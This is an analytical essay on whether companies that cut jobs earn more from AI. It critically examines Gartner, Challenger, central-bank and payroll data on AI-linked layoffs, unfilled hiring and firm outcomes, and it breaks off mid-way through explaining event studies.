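Even without knowing what caused what, an investor can still tell from the equal rates that a job cut was a poor sign of whether a company's AI was working. In the invented split, an investor who knew nothing about a company would give it a 40% chance of higher ROI, and learning that it had cut jobs wouldn't change that number.

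The survey is also good evidence that cutting jobs is not enough to secure a return, because roughly four in five of the companies with modest or negative returns had cut jobs. Poitevin's remark to Angelo that "looking only at layoffs is shortsighted" fits the data well, but the data don't establish the claim that layoffs do not create returns.

### A study that could identify cause

A better study would follow companies over time as they cut jobs at different dates. Researchers would record when each company made its cut, how deep it was, and whether it was replacement, hiring restraint or repositioning. They would then match each company with others that hadn't yet cut jobs but had the same industry, size, sales growth and AI spending.

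Suppose one insurer cuts 8% of its jobs in early 2026, and its profit margin rises from 10% to 13% over two years. A matched insurer waits until 2028 to cut jobs, and its margin rises from 10% to 12% over the same period. The second insurer's rise estimates what would have happened to the first without the cut, so the estimated effect of the cut is 1 percentage point rather than 3. Comparing early cutters with later ones helps because both are the kind of company that cuts jobs. The staggered dates also make it harder to mistake a recession or a better AI model for an effect of the cuts. Before trusting the estimate, the researchers would check that the matched companies' margins had moved together in the years before the first cut.

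The outcomes should come from audited accounts, not executives' impressions. But company accounts show profit, not the return on AI, so the researchers would also need project records that list spending on AI, severance, retraining and rehiring. Following the companies for at least two years would capture savings that come after the severance payments and some of the costs of understaffing.

Even with matching, managers would still choose when to cut jobs, perhaps because they expect a bad year that outsiders can't yet see. A large employer could avoid this problem with an experiment. A company with 40 similar contact centres could install the same AI in all of them, then randomly choose 20 to leave vacancies unfilled for two years. The company would learn whether having fewer staff added to the financial return from the AI, though the result might not apply to other kinds of work.

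## Counts of layoffs and the reasons companies give

Gartner's survey doesn't show why the companies cut jobs. Journalists often get companies' stated reasons from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that employers pay to help laid-off staff find new work. Each month it adds up the job cuts US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave, such as a closing, a restructuring, economic conditions or AI.

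By this count, employers blamed AI for 54,836 job cuts in 2025 and nearly as many, 49,135, in the first four months of 2026. Blumenfeld (2026) announced the firm's newest totals in *Challenger Report* on 3 December, and *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (International Business Times, 2026) reported the AI figures.

| Period | Cuts blamed on AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
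|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 5% |
| January to April 2026 | 49,135 | about 301,000 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

Among the reasons companies gave for US job cuts in 2025, AI ranked far behind ordinary business reasons (BenefitsPRO, *us job cuts soar 54 to highest level since 2020*, 2025). By March 2026 it was the top reason, accounting for a quarter of that month's cuts (Trading Economics, *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*). It was still the top reason in May (Revell, *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month*, 2026).

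AI's share of announced job cuts more than quadrupled between 2025 and 2026, partly because cuts for other reasons fell. Cuts blamed on AI rose to 2.6 times their 2025 level, while cuts for all other reasons fell by half, from about 1.12 million to 550,000. Roughly half of that drop was in government. If employers had announced as many total cuts in 2026 as in 2025, AI's share would have been 12%.

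The monthly figures also fluctuate because Challenger counts a plan when the company announces it, however long the cuts take. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, the sector's highest total since at least 2012. In Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, announced cuts rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. One plan that will take about four years probably makes up much of a single month's total.

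It isn't always clear what employers mean by AI. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer products makers and insurers were now "tying AI and automation to long-term plans". In a factory, automation can mean robots and conveyor belts. Thomas O'Connor of Gartner told Supply Chain Management Review that automated factories and distribution centres threaten more supply chain jobs than AI does.

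### Gartner's analysis of 2025 job losses

Gartner's analysts have also studied job losses directly, sorting them into replacement, hiring restraint, repositioning and causes unrelated to AI. Nate Suda presented results covering nearly 1.4 million jobs at a Gartner finance conference in 2026, and CFO Brew reported these shares:

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any link to AI | 21% | 13% |
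| Repositioning | 17% | 7% |
| Hiring restraint | about 4% | 0.3% |
| Replacement | under 1% | about 1% |

Most of the replacement in the second half happened at just two companies.

The second column, unlike the first, doesn't add up. Repositioning, hiring restraint and replacement come to 8.3%, not 13%. The 0.3% for hiring restraint is probably the reason. O'Connor's presentation to supply chain managers put hiring restraint in the second half of 2025 at "less than 5%", and a figure just under 5% would bring the total to 13%. The 0.3% may be an error, or it may measure something narrower.

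O'Connor's figures came from 255 companies and more than 1.1 million jobs, all in the second half of the year. O'Connor also put replacement at about 1%. The 1.1 million jobs may be the second-half portion of Suda's 1.4 million, though neither publication confirms this.

If so, the first half accounted for only about 300,000 of the job losses. Over the whole year, about 15% of the losses would have been linked in some way to AI, and replacement by AI would account for roughly 14,000. The fall from 21% to 13% would also mean less than it seems, because Gartner would have examined a much larger and perhaps quite different group of companies in the second half.

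Gartner's *Forget Layoffs* puts the share of layoffs unrelated to AI at 79%, which matches Suda's figure of 21% linked to AI in the first half, but it describes the unrelated layoffs as companies moving staff and money towards AI products. Suda counted such moves as linked to AI. His version makes more sense, since a company that closes one business to pay for AI has cut those jobs partly because of AI.

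Challenger counted 54,836 job cuts in 2025 that employers attributed to AI. That falls between two figures implied by Gartner's percentages: about 14,000 jobs lost to replacement by AI and about 200,000 lost with any link to AI. The comparison is rough because the two firms didn't count the same companies, but it suggests that many employers who cite AI are referring to repositioning.

Gartner and Challenger seem to disagree about 2026. Gartner said in its supply chain presentation that there were no signs of AI-driven layoffs accelerating so far that year, but in four months Challenger had counted almost as many AI cuts as in all of 2025. Like Gartner, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, was sceptical, writing that he saw "zero evidence of job losses because of AI" in weekly payroll data.

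Companies may have started mentioning AI more often without replacing more people with it. But about two-thirds of the AI cuts in Challenger's 2026 count came after April, and AI agents have improved since then, so Gartner's assessment may well be out of date.

### How 80% of companies and 1% of layoffs fit together

About 80% of companies in Gartner's survey had reduced their workforce, but in its analysis of job losses, only about 1% came from replacement.

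Suppose there are 100 companies, and 80 of them cut 500 jobs each, for a total of 40,000. At 78 of those companies, the cuts come from weak sales or reorganizations. At the other two, AI has taken over the work of 200 of the 500 people who leave each company. Then 80% of the companies have cut jobs, but AI has taken over the work in only 400 of the 40,000 jobs cut, or 1%.

The two numbers differ partly because the survey counts companies and the analysis of job losses counts jobs. Gartner's published material confirms this. A company that cut 5,000 jobs may have counted the same as one that cut 50 in the survey, but its cut counts 100 times as much in the analysis.

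The survey covered only large companies that were piloting or using automation, so the 80% figure doesn't apply to companies in general. The choice of companies can't explain why replacement is so rare, though, because companies that use AI should be more likely than others to replace staff with it.

The 1% covers only replacement, but Gartner hasn't made clear which causes the 80% covers. If executives reported reductions of every kind, the 80% would include companies that had lost a contract or closed a factory.

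The survey may also have included job reductions that companies never announced as layoffs. An executive could reasonably answer yes if the company had shrunk by not replacing people who resigned. Companies rarely announce such reductions, so a layoff count would miss most of them. The published material doesn't confirm this explanation. The distinction between layoffs and other reductions also isn't sharp, because Gartner's analysis of job losses includes some hiring freezes.

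The difference between counting companies and counting jobs probably doesn't fully explain the gap. If the 280 companies with reductions averaged 10,000 employees and each cut 1% of its staff because AI did their work, they would have cut 28,000 jobs. That is twice the roughly 14,000 that Gartner's analysis implies for all the companies it covered in 2025. So either AI wasn't doing the work of the employees who were cut at most of the 280 companies, or most of their AI-related reductions weren't announced.

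The first possibility seems more likely, because most companies were getting only small productivity gains from AI in 2025. If so, cuts made for other reasons would have heavily diluted any effect of replacing workers with AI on the returns in the survey.

### AI washing

Companies have good reasons to blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. Falling sales make a company look weak, and laying off people it hired two years earlier makes its managers look careless. A company that says AI has made it more efficient sounds well run. Gartner argues that chief executives of technology companies describe layoffs this way because the stock market rewards this, though researchers disagree about the reward.

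Sam Altman thinks that some companies falsely blame AI for layoffs and that AI also displaces some workers, which is a fair starting point. He has interests on both sides because he heads OpenAI, which sells AI that can do people's work but would rather not be blamed for unemployment.

Subtracting Gartner's replacement figure from Challenger's AI figure wouldn't measure AI washing. If a software company closes an old product line to pay for data centres and cites AI as the reason, it is telling the truth, even though AI hasn't taken over anyone's work. The claim becomes misleading if the company implies that AI now does the laid-off workers' jobs.

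Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) passed on a useful test from Challenger and the labour data firm Lightcast: a layoff plan should name the work that AI changes. If an insurer announces that AI now sorts incoming claims and that it needs 200 fewer clerks, outsiders can check a year later whether it has hired clerks again, which would tell them little if it had announced only that it was becoming an "AI-first" company.

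Employers can also have reasons not to cite AI when they cut jobs. Ma and colleagues found that employees tend to speak worse of AI after AI-linked layoffs, so a manager who needs the remaining staff to use the new tools might prefer to call the cut a restructuring. Challenger would then record it as a restructuring, so its AI figure can be too low as well as too high.

Laid-off workers have less reason to protect the company's image. In a survey by the polling firm Gallup, described in Supply Chain Management Review, only a small fraction of them named AI as the main reason they had lost their jobs. But workers often can't tell whether AI was the reason, because someone who loses a job in a general reorganization may never learn that the company planned it around an AI system.

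### Jobs that companies never filled

If a company that used to hire 50 graduates a year now hires 20 because AI does the routine work, 30 people miss out on a job, but nobody gets laid off. Counts of announced layoffs don't include these lost jobs, so a small number of AI layoffs doesn't prove that AI has had a small effect on employment.

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, which helps states and employers prepare workers for AI, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The report estimates that there would have been about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if employment had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019. The actual number was about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. That is more than seven times the number of job cuts that employers have blamed on AI since the start of 2025, by Challenger's count.

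*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported the researchers' explanation that companies never hired the missing workers. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

The researchers cautioned that AI may not explain the whole gap. Higher interest rates make companies more reluctant to expand, and many companies hired far more people than usual during the pandemic and have since shrunk. The timing supports this caution, because the decline began only about five months after the release of ChatGPT. Very few companies could have been using it to avoid hiring by then, so AI is a more plausible cause of the later losses than of the early ones.

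The estimate also depends heavily on the trend line. If the expected number of jobs were 1% lower, the shortfall would shrink by more than a fifth. Economies change over 20 years, and nobody can be sure to within 1% how many office jobs there would have been without AI.

The report's figures on job advertisements are more direct evidence of an effect from AI. In industries where AI use is widespread, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy it had barely changed. Higher interest rates alone wouldn't obviously produce that difference, but some of the industries that use AI most, such as software, also hired heavily during the pandemic.

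RAISE US has its own interests. It launched with help from Anthropic and OpenAI's Foundation, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026). Because it prepares workers for AI, it has some reason to emphasize disruption, though the researchers' caveats weaken their headline number.

Payroll records provide better evidence that AI has reduced hiring of young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI fell 16% relative to less exposed ones. Employment among experienced workers stayed stable.

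The researchers controlled for shocks to individual companies by looking for a larger drop in the exposed roles than in other roles. If a bank has a bad year and hires fewer young people in every role, the method doesn't count that as an effect of AI. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks instead of helping people do them, and the result held when the researchers left out technology companies. The method can't rule out every other cause, since a company may cut back on junior programmers after a hiring boom while still needing junior nurses.

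Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect of AI on unemployment among recent graduates and didn't find one. They used US government survey data for June, July and August 2026, when they expected any effect to be easiest to detect. Unemployment among recent graduates hadn't jumped compared with earlier summers, and it hadn't risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

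The official unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu also counted those who said they wanted a job. This raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but the broader rate again showed no significant increase in 2026.

The two studies can both be right. A graduate who would have become a junior programmer but works in a shop instead is not counted in the exposed occupation, but is not unemployed either. The payroll study also ended a year before the summer that Fairlie and Wu examined, and some employers may have found new uses for junior staff since then. But if AI had prevented most of 1.5 million hires, unemployment among recent graduates should have risen at least somewhat, so AI probably accounts for well under the full shortfall.

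Unfilled jobs also complicate Gartner's comparison of returns. A growing company that used AI to avoid hiring 500 people has saved on labour, but its headcount hasn't fallen, so its executive would probably report no workforce reduction. Some of the 70 or so companies without job cuts may have saved in this way, which would raise that group's returns and could hide a benefit that the other companies got from replacing workers with AI.

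## Other surveys of executives

Gartner's survey of 350 executives was unusual in covering both job cuts and financial returns. Most other surveys measure either how often AI produces financial returns or how many companies are cutting staff, so they can't show whether the companies that cut staff earn more from AI.

### How many companies see a benefit from AI

The accounting and consulting firm PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and published the results in January 2026. According to TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026), 56% had seen no cost or revenue benefit since introducing AI. This figure covers returns from AI in general and does not separate companies that cut jobs from those that kept their staff.

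*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports gloomier results from a survey run with central banks. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected employment and sales per employee at their firm over the past three years. The five possible answers ranged from a rise of more than 5% to a fall of more than 5%. For sales per employee, 89% chose "no impact", and for employment more than 90% did.

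Only 69% of the firms were using AI, though. If all the firms that reported a productivity effect were AI users, then 11 out of every 69 users, or about 16%, had seen one. The average gain over three years was 0.29% across all firms, or about 2.6% across only those that reported an effect. Both averages are rough, because the researchers counted every small effect as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%.

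PwC's 56% and the 89% from the central-bank panels can both be right. If AI helps a company cancel an expensive software contract, its costs fall but its sales per employee stay the same. The panels also include many small firms, which are less likely to use AI.

Neither survey compares job cuts with financial returns. The comparison would be difficult anyway, because so few executives in the four countries reported any effect of AI on employment.

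*The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) has better evidence on returns because it links a survey of Italian firms to their balance sheets. The researchers compared changes in results at firms that adopted AI with changes at other firms. Adoption raised both labour productivity and profitability, and shifted employment towards higher-skilled occupations. Only about 10% of the firms were using AI in 2024, so these were early adopters with older technology. The study measures the effect of adopting AI, whether or not a firm cut jobs.

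In September, Gartner (2026) reported on its survey of senior executives, which measured returns from particular uses of AI. Executives most often reported positive returns, at 40%, from optimizing IT assets and costs, which mainly saves money on suppliers, for example by finding unused software licences. The figure for automated coding was 23%. The most popular IT uses were cybersecurity threat detection and IT service desk automation, each pursued by 54% of respondents, according to the trade publication TechInformed. Gartner's announcement didn't compare returns at companies with and without job cuts.

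### One paper behind the 80% and 90% figures

Ma cited an Atlanta Federal Reserve study in which roughly nine in ten executives had seen no productivity gain from AI so far. That study is almost certainly the paper by Yotzov and colleagues, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) both published as a working paper. Both versions have the same 13 authors, sample of nearly 6,000 executives, and forecasts.

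The two summaries give slightly different figures for the same survey. In the Atlanta Fed's summary, "more than 80 percent" of firms reported no impact on employment or productivity, while in the revised NBER version the figure is "nine-in-ten". Citing them as separate findings would count the same executives twice. The Atlanta Fed ran only the American part of the survey. The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia ran the others.

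The survey by Baslandze and colleagues uses different data, although the Atlanta Fed took part and one of its economists, Brent Meyer, worked on both papers. The survey combined 603 responses from a panel of US finance chiefs, collected in November and December 2025, with 145 from other groups of financial executives. The median company had 118 employees.

These executives perceived a gain of around 2% in 2025 alone, several times what Yotzov and colleagues found over three years. Part of the difference is probably because Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee, which tends to lag behind the improvements executives perceive. So "no productivity gain so far" often means that no gain has reached the company's sales.

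### What the 3% figure means

At a conference for HR managers in October 2026, Gartner presented a figure of 3%, which sounds much worse than either 56% or 89%. News outlets differed on whether this was the share of organizations saving money with AI, meeting their targets, or exceeding them, which are very different claims.

IT-Online's *Three actions HR must take to realise growth from AI* (2026), which appears to follow Gartner's announcement closely, reports that 97% of organizations can't achieve their "desired cost savings through productivity alone". Kelly (2026) used a broader version in the headline, *Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point*. The table applies each wording to a company that wanted to save $10 million through productivity gains and saved $8 million.

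| | Wording | Is the company in the 3%? |
|---|---|---|
| IT-Online | 97% can't achieve "desired cost savings through productivity alone" | No |
| Moore | 3% have "hit productivity and savings goals" | No |
| TechSpot | 3% are "exceeding their cost-saving targets" | No, and it still wouldn't be if it had saved exactly $10 million |
| Kelly | 3% "have recorded cost savings with AI" | Yes |

As IT-Online words the finding, the 97% could include many companies that saved substantial amounts, but less than they had hoped. The figure depends as much on how ambitious the targets were as on how well the AI worked. Gartner analyst CV Viverito said that organizations "will not generate cost savings from AI at this point", which is a broader claim than the 97% supports.

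The words "through productivity alone" also matter, because saved time doesn't lower payroll if a company keeps everyone. The 3% figure is therefore as consistent with the view that layoffs are a mistake as with the view that productivity gains save little money until a company reduces its workforce. Gartner has not published a comparison that would distinguish between these views.

Some articles also imply that the 3% came from a survey of 297 HR chiefs. Gartner did survey 297 of them in July 2026, but IT-Online attributes a different result to that survey, that 78% of leaders had no alignment on where AI creates value. The article doesn't name a survey for the 97%. A third figure, that only 21% of the time AI freed up went to more innovative work, came from 1,865 employees in the second quarter of 2026. It doesn't measure financial returns, and the other 79% of the time wasn't necessarily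 wasted, since an accountant who spends a free hour checking invoices more carefully may save the company money.

Another 3% figure is easy to confuse with Gartner's. Stoller (2026), in *AI's ROI problem is becoming HR's problem*, wrote that 3% of nearly 17,000 AI projects at large US companies in the S&P 500 reported a financial result, such as cost savings or new revenue. The AI-Driven Enterprise Institute produced the count by looking at projects instead of surveying executives. Companies may have good reasons not to publish a project's financial results, so 3% is the minimum share that made or saved money.

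### Surveys about job cuts

Customer service is one of the areas where AI is most useful, so it is a good place to look for AI replacing workers. Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders worldwide in September and October 2025. In April, Gartner (2026) reported that 31% had laid off frontline staff in response to AI or planned to by the end of March 2027.

The 31% figure combines layoffs with plans for layoffs. In an earlier announcement, also about 321 customer service leaders, Gartner said only 20% had reduced headcount because of AI. If both announcements describe the same survey, at least 11% of the leaders had planned layoffs but not made any.

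A much larger group, 63%, said they were reducing frontline headcount gradually by not replacing people who left. This is hard to reconcile with the 20% unless many of them had only just started or didn't think of AI as the cause. In addition, 85% were adding tasks to their staff's jobs and 75% were moving staff into new roles. A call centre manager would count towards all three figures if, over a year, 30 of the centre's 300 staff left without being replaced and another 40 were trained to handle complicated complaints.

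Gartner published no returns for these companies. But this survey suggests that a large share of the "workforce reductions" in the 350-person survey, which Gartner conducted around the same time, may have been unfilled vacancies rather than layoffs.

Gartner's newest survey, conducted in August 2026, covered the plans of 150 finance executives at organizations with annual revenue of at least $250 million. IT-Online's *Enterprises risk undermining AI returns* (2026) reported that 54% planned to fund their 2027 increases in AI spending through "SG&A headcount and cost reductions". SG&A (selling, general and administrative) covers functions such as sales, finance and HR.

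The 54% covers other cost reductions as well as layoffs. It may simply be everyone who didn't have a new budget, since another 46% planned to use new money and the two figures add up to 100%. In Woollacott's breakdown, only a quarter of organizations named savings on headcount or consultancy, while 23% were moving money from other departments and 15% were cutting software spending. Because that quarter includes savings on consultancy, the share paying for AI by cutting their own staff could be well below it.

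Job cuts are still common in these companies' plans. Seventy percent expected AI to reduce their sales and administrative headcount, but only 41% planned to cut their overall workforce, and 43% planned to expand it. Many companies therefore expect to shrink some departments without shrinking overall. With only 150 respondents, the two-point gap between planned cuts and planned growth is too small to be meaningful.

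Nauman Abbasi, the Gartner analyst who presented the results, criticized finance chiefs for treating AI as a way to reduce costs and for demanding that it pay for itself within 12 months. Gartner also warned that companies could lose institutional knowledge if they cut staff before the AI was ready. Both points are reasonable, but the survey couldn't test them because the executives were describing budgets for a year that hadn't started.

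### The claim that 55% of employers regret their cuts

Articles about AI layoffs often state that 55% of employers regret them. The figure most likely comes from a 2025 survey for Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software. In that survey, 39% of business leaders said they had made employees redundant because of AI, and 55% of those leaders admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies.

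The 55% applies only to leaders who had cut jobs. As a share of everyone in the survey, it is about 21%. ITPro mentions a 2025 survey of British technology leaders in which "a third had cut staff in favour of AI, but later regretted" it. That could mean a third of all the leaders had cut staff and regretted it, or a third had cut staff and some of them regretted it.

Executives can also admit to wrong decisions without wishing that the cuts had never happened. If a bank lays off 200 people, 180 of them in jobs that AI now does well and 20 whom it soon finds it still needs, its chief executive could truthfully admit to wrong decisions and still think the layoffs saved a lot of money.

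The figure is weak evidence about returns because it contains no financial results and has no comparison group. Leaders who kept all their staff might also have regrets, for example about falling behind on costs. Orgvue has an interest in the message as well, since companies that fear laying off the wrong people are good customers for its planning software. The figure is still decent evidence that companies often carried out early AI layoffs badly, and many of them did so with AI far less capable than today's.

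### Signs that cutting jobs can pay

Of the leaders who had cut jobs, 55% admitted to wrong decisions, so up to 45% were satisfied with theirs, a large minority for such an early stage of the technology. Finance chiefs were still planning cuts in August 2026, when many companies had a year or more of experience with AI agents. They might be repeating a mistake, but they see their own companies' accounts, and some have probably seen cuts work.

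Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years and to reduce employment by 0.7%. Among about 2,800 British firms, the larger ones expected both bigger job losses from AI and bigger productivity gains, which would make sense if replacing staff produced some of the gains. However, firms that expected their workforce to grow also expected bigger productivity gains. For them, AI would be a way to grow faster with their existing staff.

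Reduced hiring seems likely to matter more than layoffs. In a follow-up question to some of the British firms that expected AI to lower their employment, hiring fewer people accounted for about two-thirds of the reduction. Hiring less avoids severance pay and probably hurts morale less, so it could be more profitable than layoffs.

The clearest example of a saving comes from work previously done by outside consultants. Stoller reported that the pizza chain Domino's now spends $20 to $30 a week on AI agents that track competitors' prices, down from thousands of dollars a month for a team of consultants. Even if the consultants cost only $2,000 a month, Domino's would be spending about $1,300 a year instead of $24,000. The numbers come from Brainbase Labs, which runs the agents, and may leave out setup costs. Still, the saving was many times the agents' running cost. Since the consultants weren't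 employees of Domino's, an executive there could report this return without reporting any workforce reduction.

A survey could easily use data on such savings. It would need to ask each company how much labour cost, including contractors, it had cut because of AI, and how much it had earned from AI in total. It could then compare companies that had cut a lot with those that had cut little.

### Biases in executive surveys

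Verifying that survey respondents are executives can be hard. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80% of respondents in some paid online surveys of specialized groups were impostors. The fee gives people a reason to claim to be finance chiefs. The American and British central-bank panels pay nothing, and their staff or partners recruit executives by telephone and confirm their position and company.

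Surveys of genuine executives can still disagree widely. In November 2025, 78% of the American firms in the study by Yotzov and colleagues were using AI. In December, the US Census Bureau's business survey put the share at 18%. The Census Bureau's sample probably contains more very small businesses, and the two surveys define AI use differently. Since these estimates of how many companies use AI differ by more than a factor of four, researchers will find it even harder to agree on how many profit from it.

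Executives also have little direct experience with AI. Those in the four-country survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% didn't use it at all. Most of what they know about its effects must come from their staff, and a manager who requested funding for an AI project is unlikely to tell the chief executive that it failed. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) reports that American executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 1.2% over three years, while American workers expected a rise of 0.5%. Workers also expected a smaller productivity gain, 0.9% compared with the executives' 2.3%.

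Optimism probably also skews executives' survey answers somewhat. Ma and colleagues analysed how managers talked about AI in about 10,000 earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. The tone was consistently positive and had no significant relationship with productivity, though managers have more reason to sound confident on an earnings call than in an anonymous survey.

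Executives do know their companies well in other respects. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives' forecasts of sales and employment closely matched what happened a year later. Judging how much of a change AI caused is harder, because company accounts don't record it.

Vague questions make the answers even harder to compare. TechInformed noted that Gartner's announcement of its September survey doesn't define the minimum for a "positive return". One executive might count any project that covers its costs, while another might require a 20% gain.

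The organizations that pay for surveys also decide which results to publicize. Gartner, PwC and Orgvue all sell services to companies worried about AI. A result such as "97% fall short" brings in more clients than a finding that most companies are doing reasonably well, even if the survey contains both.

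## Company accounts and share prices

Executives often have to guess how much AI changed their company's results. Accounts and share prices don't depend on those guesses, but researchers still have to separate AI's effect from everything else that affects a company.

*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) compares the accounts of listed companies that adopted AI with those of similar companies that didn't. Since late 2022, the adopters have added staff more slowly, and their revenue per employee and profit margins seem to have risen. This is some of the best evidence that leaner staffing and higher profits can go together, but the study tests the effect of adopting AI, not of cutting jobs.

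### Finding adopters and matching them

Rice and Guerrini, who work at the Central Bank of Ireland and the European Central Bank, started with transcripts of about 340,000 earnings calls from 2010 to 2025. They searched for terms such as "machine learning" and "ChatGPT", then used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to classify whether each sentence showed that the company was using or investing in AI. The model accepted a statement by the freight company XPO that it had deployed AI models to improve the flow of goods through its network, but rejected another company's remark that "AI is top of mind for everyone today". The model's labels matched the researchers' own on 87% of 500 hand-labelled sentences.

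A company counted as an adopter once it had made such statements in two consecutive quarters. This rule filters out passing remarks, but it still measures what managers tell investors, so a company that uses AI without telling them could be counted as a non-adopter.

Adopters were already larger and growing faster than non-adopters, so Rice and Guerrini tried to match each adopter with a non-adopter in the same sector that had looked similar over the previous two years. They combined 15 characteristics, including size, growth, margins and debt, into a propensity score, which estimates how likely a company is to adopt AI, and chose the non-adopter with the closest score. They found good matches for 1,296 of the 2,756 adopters, so the results may not apply to the rest.

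They then estimated the effect of AI as the adopter's change over time minus its match's change, as in the earlier example of the two insurers.

In a draft from March 2026, Rice and Guerrini found almost no effect on employment growth when they compared all adopters with all non-adopters. But after matching, adopters' employment growth was 1.1 points a year lower.

### Slower employment growth and possibly higher margins

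In June, at a conference in Finland, Rice and Guerrini presented results for the periods before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The table gives the average percentage-point difference between adopters and their matches over roughly the first three years after adoption. The 95% ranges come from the study's standard errors.

| | Before late 2022 | Since late 2022 | 95% range since late 2022 |
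|---|---|---|---|
| Employment growth per year | −0.3 | −0.7 | −1.3 to −0.1 |
| Revenue growth per year | −1.8 | +0.7 | −0.9 to +2.4 |
| Growth in revenue per employee per year | −1.4 | +1.6 | −0.1 to +3.3 |
| Operating margin before depreciation | −0.4 | +2.2 | −0.1 to +4.5 |

In the recent period, only the fall in employment growth is clearly different from zero. The gains in revenue per employee and in margins are marginally significant. If AI had no effect, differences this large would each occur by chance about 6% or 7% of the time.

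For a company with 10,000 employees, 0.7 points is 70 fewer people after a year. Most companies could reach that number by leaving some vacancies unfilled, and the accounts don't show whether they did that or laid people off.

Rice and Guerrini conclude that AI began to replace labour after ChatGPT. But the earlier estimate for employment, −0.3, has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so the true effect could easily have been −0.7 in both periods. The evidence for a change in revenue per employee is stronger, because a swing from −1.4 to +1.6 is hard to attribute to chance. The early losses fit a productivity J-curve, in which a new technology lowers output before raising it.

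Revenue per employee rises when revenue grows or when a company earns the same revenue with fewer people. Slower employment growth accounts for about 0.7 of the 1.6 points. The rest comes from faster revenue growth, which could be chance. Still, adopters' revenue didn't clearly suffer when their employment grew more slowly, and it probably would have if they had badly needed more people.

The 2.2-point gain in margins would be large if it's real, worth $22 million a year at a company with $1 billion of revenue, but there are reasons to be careful with it.

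The first problem is that this margin leaves out depreciation, which is how companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they use it. If the company saves $22 million a year in payroll by buying servers that add $25 million a year in depreciation, its margin rises by 2.2 points but its profit before tax falls by $3 million. The problem is smaller for companies that rent AI from a cloud provider, since the rent usually counts as an operating cost.

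In the recent period, margins also failed the check that matched companies had moved together beforehand (p = 0.030), so some of the 2.2 points may come from a difference that existed before adoption. The presentation labels this p-value as a minimum, which suggests it is the lowest of five, one for each quarter tested. Chance alone would produce at least one that low about one time in seven, so the failure is a reason for caution but doesn't refute the result. Employment and revenue passed the check, and revenue per employee passed more narrowly (p = 0.095).

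The March draft was also less favourable to AI. It counted a company as an adopter after a single statement and used a slightly different set of 1,333 matched pairs. In that draft, Rice and Guerrini found no significant gain in revenue per employee or in any of three profit margins. In the June results, the margin gain disappears when they average over the whole period from 2010.

The result may not carry over to the large companies in Gartner's survey either. When Rice and Guerrini grouped adopters by assets, employment growth fell by 1.9 points at mid-sized companies but by an insignificant 0.5 points at large ones. Revenue per employee at the large companies didn't rise. But these averages cover the whole period, so they may not show a recent improvement.

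Higher interest rates and the end of the technology hiring boom could also explain some of the pattern. A company planning a restructuring may start talking about AI and hire less at the same time, even if the AI does very little. The fall in employment growth remains when Rice and Guerrini leave out US technology companies, but that addresses only some of these objections.

### Why adoption results can't settle the question about job cuts

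Rice and Guerrini compared companies that use AI with companies that don't, while Gartner compared AI users that had high returns with those that had low returns. AI adoption could raise profits on average even if job cuts added nothing.

The averages in the table do not show whether the companies that slowed their hiring were the ones whose margins rose. If half of the adopters slowed their employment growth by 1.4 points and gained nothing in margins, while the other half kept hiring as before and raised their margins by 4.4 points through better products, the averages would still be −0.7 and +2.2. It is just as possible that all of the gains went to the companies that slowed their hiring. Rice and Guerrini could test this by checking whether margins rose most at the adopters whose workforces grew least, although that comparison would have its own confounders.

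Earlier research shows that companies can gain from AI while they grow. Rice and Guerrini cite a study by Babina and colleagues of companies that invested in AI between 2010 and 2018. These companies' sales, workforces and market values all grew faster, mostly because they developed new products, but their sales per worker didn't rise. Rice and Guerrini also cite a European Investment Bank study, which found that AI raised labour productivity by about 4% at European companies without job losses. Both studies mostly concern older AI, which was much less able to do office work.

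### How an event study works

Accounts can take years to reflect a job cut, while share prices react within minutes. Researchers measure the reaction with an event study, which estimates how far a share moved beyond what the general market would predict. The difference is the abnormal return:

expected return = α + β × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

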